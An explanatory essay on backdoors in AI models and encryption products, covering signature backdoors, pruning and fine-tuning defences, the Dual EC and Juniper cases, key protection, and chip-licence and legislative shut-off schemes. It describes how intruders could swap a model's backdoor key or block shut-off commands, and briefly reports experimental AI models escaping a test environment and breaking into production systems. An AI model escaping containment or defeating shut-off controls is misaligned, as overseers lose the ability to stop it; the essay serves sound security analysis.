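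Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They would like similar defences for richer classes of functions, but they also describe a backdoored logical formula in which every gate receives only common combinations of inputs, even when the input contains the trigger.

The two 2024 papers make opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls. In the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs, but the trigger is drawn at random. In the analysis by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the attacker cannot choose the distribution but can target any input, which better describes Snoogle or a developer with a maintenance command. The positive results from the game do not carry over directly to signature backdoors, because the key-holder constructs those triggers deliberately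 and a random draw would almost never produce one.

### Proving that training was honest

A bank could also try to keep backdoors out from the start. A supplier can prove cryptographically that it ran a computation correctly, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. If the bank and Snoogle agree on the data and the training procedure, Snoogle could attach such a proof to the finished model. That would rule out adding a signature verifier to the model or altering its weights after training.

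It would not rule out backdoors planted through the random numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues listed three ways in 2022 to certify those as well:

- The bank generates them and supplies them along with the data.
- Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, and at least one of the servers is honest.

In joint generation, each server can pick a secret number and send a sealed commitment to it. Once all the servers have committed, they reveal their numbers, add them up and keep the last digit of the total. If one honest server picks its last digit at random, that digit of the total is random too, whatever the others picked. Without the commitments, the last server to answer could choose its number to produce any total it wanted.

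Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also covers only the computation, so it suits a bank that lacks computers but has its own experts. If Snoogle also selects the data, the proof would confirm that Snoogle trained correctly on that data, including any poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues left the case where the supplier provides the expertise to future work.

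### Fine-tuning and pruning in practice

Most customers would try something simpler, such as training the model further on clean data or pruning it. Gradient descent can leave a signature verifier untouched, so further training can't be relied on to disable a backdoor that uses one. Backdoors that the model learned in training lack this protection, but tests from 2025 and 2026 show very uneven results.

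*CatBack* (2025) comes closest to the loan example because its models classify rows of a table. The defence pruned up to 90% of the units in certain layers, then fine-tuned the model for five passes through the data. In one type of network, accuracy recovered but the backdoor usually still worked. In another, the defence removed the backdoor on smaller datasets with two categories but failed on a large dataset and on one with more categories.

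The same treatment can also succeed on one task and fail on another. In *Patronus* (2025), pruning reduced one backdoor's success rate from 75.9% to 14.6% on film reviews, but only from 87.9% to 55.5% on offensive tweets. Models without a backdoor scored 8.0% and 30.9% on the same measure, so pruning removed most of the backdoor's effect on reviews but left much of it on tweets. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases.

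For image classifiers, *TARE* (2026) found that success in disabling a backdoor depends on the details of each experiment as well as on the method. After the same kind of fine-tuning, triggers still worked 1.5% of the time for backdoors from a standard benchmark and 36.9% of the time for backdoors the researchers had planted themselves. The researchers first reported that pruning and retraining the last convolutional layer had removed 18 of 32 backdoors, but that number fell to zero after they corrected mistakes in their code.

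Removing a backdoor can also damage the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* measured how many programming problems two language models solved at the first attempt, averaged over four kinds of backdoor.

| Model | No treatment | Ordinary pruning | Fine-tuning | The paper's selective pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 11.3% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
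| Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct | 49.0% | 2.2% | 30.9% | 47.6% |

Ordinary pruning left the stronger model almost unable to program. Selective pruning did far less damage, but it must first identify the units involved in the backdoor, so it cannot remove a backdoor blindly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a one-step pruning method, tested on four language models, either failed to remove the backdoor or damaged the model. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), seven passes of safety training reduced a backdoor's success rate to 4.3% but considerably weakened the model's reasoning and instruction-following. Pruning 20% to 30% of the weights left the success rate at 98% or more.

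All these researchers had the triggers and could measure what was left of the backdoor. A bank that has never seen a trigger can measure only the damage to the model, so it cannot tell whether one pass of training was enough, or even seven. An administrator trying to disable a developer's emergency access has the same problem. The developer can check whether the access still works at any time by sending a trigger, but the administrator may record the trigger.

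## Stolen and replaced keys

An attacker who could remove a backdoor may prefer to take it over. They can do so without breaking the cryptography if they steal the owner's key or replace it with their own. The best-documented cases involve encryption products. In the early 1990s, the US government was already designing backdoors in such products for its exclusive use.

### Backdoors that only the designer can open

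Young and Yung (1996), in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*, asked whether customers should trust encryption devices that they cannot inspect. A dishonest manufacturer could store its own public key in the device. The device would use that key to encrypt the customer's secrets, then hide the result among numbers that look random. Only the manufacturer could decrypt the hidden secrets, because only it has the matching private key. An engineer who takes the device apart can find the public key and learn how the backdoor works, but cannot use it.

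Cryptographers call this an asymmetric backdoor. The signature backdoor for classifiers is of the same kind.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls access of this kind NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back at least to Clipper, a 1993 NSA design for encryption hardware. Clipper encrypted each user's key a second time, under a key that the government held.

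The claim that "nobody but us" can open a backdoor assumes that outsiders cannot calculate the private key from the public one. It also assumes that buildings, staff and computer networks are secure, because the claim fails if someone copies the private key or replaces the public one.

### Two points and a secret number

Dual EC, the random-number generator from the NIST standard, shows how such a backdoor works. Computers use random numbers as secret keys and as nonces, which are values that a protocol uses once and sends in the open. A generator like Dual EC stretches a little true randomness into a long stream of numbers. Its internal state, a secret number, determines everything it will produce, so nobody should be able to work out the state from the output.

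Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point P by a whole number s to get another point, sP, but nobody knows a feasible way to find s from P and sP. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Writing x(·) for a point's horizontal coordinate, the generator does two things with its current state s:

- It outputs x(sQ), without the first 16 bits.
- It replaces s with x(sP).

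Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. He sees one full output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. From then on he can calculate the whole stream, including the numbers that the user's computer turns into secret keys.

A toy version uses powers instead of curve points and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Let Q be 5 and d be 3. Then P is 10, the remainder of 5³ = 125. If the secret state is 7, the generator outputs 17, the remainder of 5⁷, and its next state is 14, the remainder of 10⁷. The key-holder can calculate 17³ from the output and also get 14. Someone who doesn't know d would have to work out that 17 came from the seventh power of 5, which is easy with numbers this small but infeasible on the curve.

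Whoever chooses the points P and Q can easily know d by picking it first and calculating one point from the other. No one has publicly shown how anyone else could work out d from the points. Checkoway and colleagues point out that doing so would mean breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

### From standard to withdrawal

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstruct in *Dual EC* how the generator became a standard. Its supporters presented it at a NIST workshop in July 2004. That October, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the standards project where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

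Two employees at Certicom had discovered the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the American standards committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST published the standard with the NSA's points in June 2006. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and products with other points could not get the federal certification that many buyers required.

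In the first version, the backdoor usually failed if software mixed extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request and an eavesdropper with the key saw no more than 30 bytes at once. A March 2007 revision added one more state update after each request, officially to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues note that a simpler and faster change would have given the same protection, and that the one NIST adopted repaired the backdoor.

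Dan Shumow and Ferguson announced the possible backdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number d or ever would. Such evidence would be hard to find, because someone who knows d can use it on recorded traffic without touching the victim's machine.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a widely used software library. The following April, NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It told users to switch as quickly as possible and later made the removal final.

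Richard George, a technical director at the NSA until 2011, gave a more innocent account in May 2014. He said the agency had wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and exploit them in real life, and that no one had done it. But a team that included Bernstein had posted such a demonstration a month earlier. They put their own points into commercial software libraries, recorded encrypted web connections, and recovered the generator's state on a small cluster of 16 processors. The maximum time this took ranged from two seconds to about three hours, depending on the library.

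Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d, the original secret key to the Dual EC backdoor. If it did, d seems to have stayed secret. The most damaging failure of Dual EC did not require anyone to learn d.

### The intruders who changed a constant

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which companies and government agencies used to run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections across the public internet. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, using its own Q in place of the NSA's.

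When Dual EC was discredited in 2013, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS had two safeguards: it used points the company had generated itself, and it passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator. Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that the second generator never ran in the normal configuration, because two routines shared a variable that one of them overwrote. The release that introduced this bug also lengthened the nonces that the devices send unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs at least 26 bytes to recover the generator's state, so the attack would have been intractable with the old length. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing the problem.

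The first safeguard depended on how Juniper chose its Q, which the company has never explained. If nobody at Juniper kept the matching d, nobody held the key to the backdoor in 2008.

By the autumn of 2012, someone had broken into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the built-in self-test so that it would still pass. Juniper shipped the altered code in official releases until December 2015. Anyone who knew the secret d for the new point could read VPN traffic from the affected devices, including traffic recorded earlier in that period.

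No test of the output could have revealed the change, because both versions produced numbers that looked equally random. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the attack by repeating the Juniper intruders' change on a NetScreen device they had bought. They installed a point whose d they knew, then decrypted VPN connections from the recorded packets alone.

An apparently unrelated change made at about the same time added a fixed administrator password to the software. The password was a shared secret, so anyone who extracted it could log in. The intruders' Q was like the public half of a key pair, so the researchers who found it still could not decrypt anyone's traffic and needed a point of their own for their demonstration.

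Juniper's first repair was to restore the original Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

Public evidence about who did it comes from journalists and Juniper itself. In 2020 Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). A September 2021 Bloomberg report, reproduced on the BreachExchange mailing list, named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It cited two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, and also reported that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the US Department of Defense insisted on it. CyberScoop noted that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible or what they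 took.

If these reports are right, the US government promoted a backdoor that only it could open, and another government then replaced the key. The NSA told a senator's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the episode, but later told them it could not find the report. Former officials say the agency changed its procedures. According to Schneier on Security's *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (2020), the agency must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a backdoor, and arrange for some kind of warning in case an adversary finds and manipulates the backdoor.

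### Replacing the key in a model

A model with a signature backdoor contains a verification key, which plays the same role as Q. An attacker at level 4 can generate his own key pair and overwrite the owner's verification key with his. He then becomes the key-holder, and the signature scheme protects his access instead of the owner's.

An intruder who replaces an Ed25519 verification key changes only 32 bytes. In a model with 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each, that is about two billionths of the 16-billion-byte file. Testing the model from outside won't reveal the swap, because the proof that the bank couldn't detect Snoogle's backdoor also applies to Snoogle trying to detect the intruder's.

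Snoogle can check for tampering by trying its own key, which the bank cannot do. If Snoogle's triggers stop working, something has changed. An intruder can evade this check by making the verifier accept either key, which requires a slightly larger alteration. Snoogle's triggers would then still work, and so would the intruder's.

Comparing files is a better check, but it only detects tampering that happens after the release. A developer can publish the cryptographic hash of the released model, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does, and customers can compare it with the hash of their own copy. The intruders at Juniper changed the source code before the release, so the hash of the official file would have matched. Storing the expected value next to the code also fails, as the altered self-test showed. Before every release, the developer has to compare the key in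 the finished model with a record kept somewhere else.

Checkoway and colleagues argue that the owner's backdoor adds risk, even though someone who can rewrite a model could attach his own verifier to one that had none. An attacker who starts from nothing usually has to make a series of invasive changes, each of which somebody might notice. If the mechanism is already there, he changes one constant, in a place where reviewers expect to see a number that means nothing to them. The argument is strongest for a developer who announces its emergency access and has it reviewed, because the reviewers will have approved everything the intruder needs except the 32-byte constant.

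Obfuscating the verifier would make the key hard to find and overwrite, although it would not prevent an intruder from adding a second one.

### The argument over exceptional access

Police and intelligence agencies have long asked technology companies for exceptional access, a built-in way to read encrypted data with a court order. The dispute over these requests is the closest thing to a long public test of whether only its owner can use a backdoor.

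*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and 13 other specialists in computing and security, is the best-known statement of the case against giving police exceptional access to encrypted data. It makes three main technical objections. First, modern systems delete each key after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Exceptional access would require someone to keep those keys or an equivalent. Second, the access mechanism would make systems more complicated, and so more prone to flaws. Third, whoever stored the keys would become an extremely attractive target, because anyone who stole them would have the same access as the police.

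The intrusion into American telephone networks that became public in 2024 seemed to prove the authors right. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had compromised several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. They got into networks where the access system that the 1994 law required was already running, and nothing in this public account suggests that they broke a cipher.

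Defenders of exceptional access reply that critics compare it with perfect security, which no product has. William Barr, then US Attorney General, argued in a 2019 speech that companies already hold comparably powerful keys for signing software updates and have managed to protect them. He thought that getting evidence about serious crimes was worth a small added risk to ordinary consumer products.

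Others have tried to design access that leaves less to steal. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed that each phone store its passcode encrypted under a key that the manufacturer keeps in a vault. Investigators would need both the phone and the manufacturer's help, and unlocking the phone would permanently disable it, so its owner would almost certainly notice. The same year, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a conversation, which requires no master key. Critics answered that users could then no longer trust their software to show who was in the conversation.

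Barr's comparison with update keys has merit, but a few employees use those keys on a fixed schedule, while police access would involve thousands of urgent requests from many agencies. Each additional person who can approve requests gives intruders another way in. Checkoway and colleagues would require anyone who proposes such a system to show that intruders could not subvert it as they did ScreenOS.

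For a backdoor in an AI model, the balance depends on how the owner plans to use it. The objection about old messages hardly applies, because a trigger changes what the model does next and does not unlock past records. A developer that keeps a shut-off command for emergencies might use its key once a year or never, so the key is more like Barr's example than like a police wiretap. Routine access for inspectors, customers or several governments would be much more like the telephone system. The objection about attractive targets applies to both uses, because a key that works on every copy of a widely used model would be worth a great deal of effort to steal.

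### Storing the key

The usual protection for a valuable private key is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates the key internally and never releases it. Other computers send the module a message and get back a signature. An intruder who takes over one of those computers cannot copy the key.

An intruder may not need to extract the signing key from the module that stores it. If the module signs whatever an authorised computer sends it, an intruder who controls that computer can get his own triggers signed for as long as he stays undetected. He can also collect signed commands to replay later, unless they expire. The owner can limit this by keeping the module disconnected, requiring a person to approve each signature, and logging every use in a place where the intruder cannot erase the record. Splitting the key among several people gives further protection. All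 of these measures also slow the owner down, which matters if the backdoor exists for emergencies.

A capability lock is harder to protect with a hardware module when users hold the keys. The module can sign a message without revealing the signing key, but the list of swaps that unlocks a tiered model has to leave the module before anyone can use it.

### Expiry and rotation

Owners also limit the damage from a theft by regularly replacing, or rotating, their keys. A model with a fixed verification key can support this if the owner uses two levels of keys. The owner keeps a root signing key offline, and the model stores the matching verification key. Once a month, say, the owner generates a working key and uses the root key to sign a short certificate containing the working key's public half and an expiry date. Each trigger includes the certificate and a signature made with the working key,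 and the model checks both.

With Ed25519, the certificate needs 256 bits for the public key, 32 for the date and 512 for the root signature. The trigger's signature adds another 512, for a total of 1,312 bits. That is still less than 1% of the lowest bits in the bank's photograph. A thief who copies the working key can use it only until the end of the month, but an administrator who controls the date that the model receives can keep an expired key working. Anyone who steals the root key can issue himself new certificates indefinitely.

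Key rotation also fails when people stop doing it. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft had issued the key in 2016. The company stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused a large outage, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023. Microsoft could not tell the board how the hackers had obtained it.

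Expiry dates also put emergency access at risk. If the developer goes bankrupt or loses the root key in a fire, nobody can issue a new certificate when the last one expires, and the model keeps running without a working backdoor. An owner who fears this more than theft will choose long expiry dates, which give a thief more time.

### Copies that the owner cannot reach

If a key is stolen and its owner finds out before it expires, the owner has to revoke it by getting every verifier to stop accepting it. This is simple with a hosted model, because the developer can install a new verification key on its own servers, which makes the stolen key useless within the hour.

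When customers run their own copies of a model, replacing a stolen key means updating every copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. If 1,000 customers each have a copy and 95% of them update, the stolen key still works on 50 copies. Juniper's customers faced the same problem in December 2015, when any device that did not get the new software kept the intruders' elliptic-curve point.

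The software around the model could check a list of revoked keys before it accepts a trigger. The designer then has to decide what the software does when it can't reach the list. If it accepts the trigger anyway, a thief can use a revoked key by blocking the connection. If it refuses, anyone who can block the connection can disable the owner's emergency access, and a customer whose machines are cut off from the internet can't use the backdoor at all.

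Whether customers update also depends on who the theft harms. If the stolen key shuts the model down, customers have good reason to install the correction, because a stranger could stop their business. If it unlocks abilities that the developer meant to restrict, users who want those abilities will keep the old version, and the thief will share the key with them. Snoogle is in the worst position, because it cannot warn the bank that a key has leaked without admitting that the key existed.

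Giving every copy its own key pair would limit the damage from a stolen key. A key that leaks from one customer would open only that customer's copy, and the developer could trace the leak. But the developer would have to store all the private keys, or the master secret from which it derives them. An intruder who got into that store could open every copy, and the developer would have to fix all of them instead of one.

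### The price of a break-in

A thief chooses the easiest way to get a signing key. Calculating it from the verification key is infeasible on any budget. Breaking into a company's network takes time and skilled people, who have to find a way in, learn how the systems fit together, avoid detection, and recognise the key or constant that matters. The Juniper intruders needed all of these skills, and enough knowledge of cryptography to know which number to change.

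AI systems that can do parts of this work make it cheaper, and the main effect may be that attackers make more attempts. Suppose each serious attempt on a well-defended key store has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker who can afford ten attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who can afford a hundred has about a 63% chance. Defenders can use the same tools to find their own weaknesses first, so the chance of success per attempt may also fall. It would have to fall to about 0.01% for an attacker who makes a hundred attempts to have only a 1% chance overall.

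None of this makes the signing key easier to calculate, and a longer key would not help. An owner can do more by using keys that expire soon and open only one copy, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, and by keeping the root key off any network an intruder could reach. The verification key is harder to isolate because it has to be in the model, which passes through the developer's build systems for every new version.

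## Remote shut-off outside the model

An administrator who can rewrite a model's weights can also delete any shut-off command inside them. A developer or government that wants a more durable shut-off can attach it to something the model depends on: the credentials it uses, the servers it runs on, or the chips inside those servers. This works on any model, with or without a backdoor in its weights.

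### Credentials, servers and chips

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. To read a mailbox or make a payment, it needs credentials such as passwords or access tokens, and whoever issued them can cancel them. Cancelling them stops the agent from acting through those accounts, but the model keeps running and any other credentials it has obtained still work.

A developer that hosts its own model can also shut it off without a backdoor, by using an administrator's login to stop the programs that run it. An intruder who steals that login can do the same, or can lock out the real administrators and keep the model running. Stopping these programs does not affect copies of the model on other people's machines.

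Stolen copies of a large model still need specialised processors, which only a few companies design, so a switch in the processor could in principle stop a copy wherever it was. But the attacker may be the chip's buyer, and physical possession lets him disconnect it from the internet, replace its software or cut into its circuits.

### A licence that runs out

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip if its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) was invalid or out of date, or if the chip lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working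 once its licence ran out.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal four-stage version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

1. **Issue.** The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file with that number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file with its private key.
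2. **Check.** On starting up, the chip confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. **Use.** The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down as it works.
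4. **Expiry.** When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. Without one, it does no more computing.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under eight days.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising licence number prevents the owner from using it twice. Because the chip counts cycles, it does not need to know the date, which an administrator could falsify. However, unused licences never expire, so an owner who had saved ten could keep a chip running for another eleven weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators demand signed proof from the chip that it has used its old ones.

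The chip never has to be online, because its owner can load the licences from a storage device. The regulator has no connection to the chip and cannot see what it is computing.

Two private keys need protection. Anyone who steals the regulator's key can write licences for any chip. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's firmware-signing key can produce official-looking firmware that skips the licence check or contains a different public key, much as the intruders did at Juniper.

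### Blocking messages and forging them

A licensed chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run, whereas a system with a command-based switch runs until somebody tells it to stop. Credentials can work either way too. An access token can expire after an hour unless access is renewed, while a password can remain valid until someone cancels it.

An attacker can usually block a message easily, by unplugging a cable or putting the machine in a shielded room, but forging a signed message is much harder. It is therefore usually easy to keep a machine running if it shuts down only when it receives a signed message, and easy to shut it down if it needs regular signed messages to keep running.

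Suppose a regulator wants a data centre to stop and its operator wants to keep it running. If the chips stop on command, the operator can block the command and run them indefinitely. If the chips need licences to run, blocking messages only hurts the operator, who would have to forge licences to keep going. Petrie (2025) chose a permission-based design for this reason in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown locations.

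A saboteur could disable a hospital's licensed chips without a key by blocking new licences until the current ones expire, whereas he would need the key to use a command-based switch. Petrie proposes making each licence last long enough, perhaps several days, for the owner to restore contact by satellite or send licences by courier.

| What the attacker does | System that stops on command | System that stops without fresh permission |
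|---|---|---|
| Blocks messages | It keeps running after the order to stop | It stops when its licence runs out |
| Steals the key and forges messages | He can stop it whenever he likes | He can keep it running after the regulator withdraws permission |
| Destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop it | Nobody can renew it, so it eventually stops for good |

Destroying the key is a serious threat only to the permission-based design, where it would make every chip permanently unusable. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

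### A buyer who opens the chip

CNAS acknowledges that the security features on commercial chips are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. If one small module decides whether the chip may run, the attacker can concentrate on that module.

Petrie's 2025 design spreads control of a chip across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as addition or passing data between parts of the chip. When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero. It then generates a 128-bit random number and works only after it receives a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

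One block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip. The design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. If each chip needed 1,000 alterations, the project would have to make at least ten million, each on features smaller than most circuit-editing tools can resolve.

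The blocks contain only public keys, which Petrie would build into the circuit so that no intruder could replace them after manufacture. But the regulator could not replace them either, even if someone stole the matching private keys. Petrie therefore suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and giving different batches of chips different keys.

So far this is only a proposed design. A flaw in the blocks could stop a legitimate customer's chips. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Customers would then take years more to replace their existing chips.

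### The AI Kill Switch Act

US legislators have proposed making companies keep a much simpler kind of switch. On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the U.S. House of Representatives lists as H.R. 9917. It would apply to companies that meet three conditions:

- They operate an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
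- They offer it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- They and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. A company that only publishes its weights for download would probably fall outside the definition. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year and would have to consider how companies release their weights.

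The secretary could order a shutdown, or a milder measure in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify compliance. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

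The sponsors describe this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill's text is broader. Covered incidents would include ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour, but also a system hiding one of its actions from a monitoring mechanism, with no minimum level of harm. The power is narrow in another way, because the secretary could act only after an incident had happened.

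Under this bill, the company would operate the shut-off and no official would hold a key, so someone who broke into the Department of Homeland Security could not shut down a model directly. But the bill has no rule for proving that an order is genuine and no requirement to protect the shut-off from intruders. It provides only for voluntary standards on shutting systems down, due within 180 days. A forger would have to deceive the company's staff, who would know that ignoring a real order could cost $20 million a day. The department could largely solve this problem by signing its orders, but that would not stop an intruder who took over the company's shut-off.

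A violation caused by a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore face no penalty.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to a single incident, in which experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. But the draft is dated July 13, at least a week before OpenAI disclosed its models' role. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason it was very unlikely that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expected companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety.

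His point about speed applies to the secretary's orders, which require consultation and a formal finding. It is weaker against the duty to keep a working switch, because a company could use its own switch immediately. The worry about a legal minimum is more serious for security, since the bill sets no minimum for protecting the switch. No switch on the company's servers could stop a model that had copied its weights elsewhere.

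### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia, an American company, designed the H20 chip to comply with US limits on selling AI chips to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit supporting documents. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

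The regulator also cited calls in the US Congress for location checks. In May 2025, Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require "security mechanisms" on advanced chips to detect smuggling. The bill had not moved through Congress by August 1, when Tang's report appeared.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply. To make it seem closer, he would have to extract the chip's signing key and put it in a machine near the server.

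Such a location check does not switch a chip off, but it can become part of a shut-off if a regulator renews licences only for chips in permitted places. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that reliable location reports could let the authorities find and deactivate chips in countries under export controls. China's regulator was therefore worried about something researchers had openly proposed, though the proposal does not show that the H20 contained it.

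Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that nobody should build them. It said a hardware kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and owners could not remove. It cited the Clipper chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws, and noted that Nvidia processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It rejected the comparison with features for erasing a lost phone, because those are optional and under the user's control.

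The argument is strongest against a secret switch that stops a chip on command, where one stolen key could halt radar systems in many countries. It applies less well to the CNAS proposal, which calls for an announced licence and rejects secret monitoring and insecure backdoors. Blocking those licences would also take time to have any effect. Hardware controls can also improve security. CNAS (2024) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a module that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run on a phone or laptop and also deters theft. That control benefits the device's owner, though, whereas a licensed chip may stop working against its owner's wishes.

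Nvidia already guards update keys of the kind Barr described. Petrie quotes its description of the H100, which lists a check that blocks unauthorised firmware and a way to revoke keys. A thief with the firmware-signing key could not disable a distant chip just by sending it a message, because someone would first have to install the altered firmware. But the theft would still affect a large number of machines.

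The denial did not satisfy Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on August 12 that Chinese authorities had spent several weeks discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. The suspected shut-off had become a commercial problem for Nvidia, although no one had publicly shown that it existed.

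### One key or fifty

Nvidia's objection about single points of failure depends partly on how many chips each key controls. Suppose a company has 200,000 AI chips spread evenly across 50 sites, and every chip stops when it receives a signed command. The company can use one key for all the chips or a separate key for the 4,000 at each site, with different people guarding the site keys in different places.

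Assume that a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any one key, and that the person guarding a key has a 95% chance of signing an emergency order within ten minutes. Assume also that the order arrives instantly and that all these events are independent.

If all 200,000 chips share one key, a thief who steals it can stop them all. If each site has its own key, he can stop only 4,000 chips, or 2%, with each key he steals. But with 50 keys to steal, the chance that he gets at least one in a year rises from 1% to about 39%. Either way, an average of 2,000 chips are exposed each year. Separate keys replace a rare total shutdown with much more frequent small ones, which is better if other sites can take over the work.

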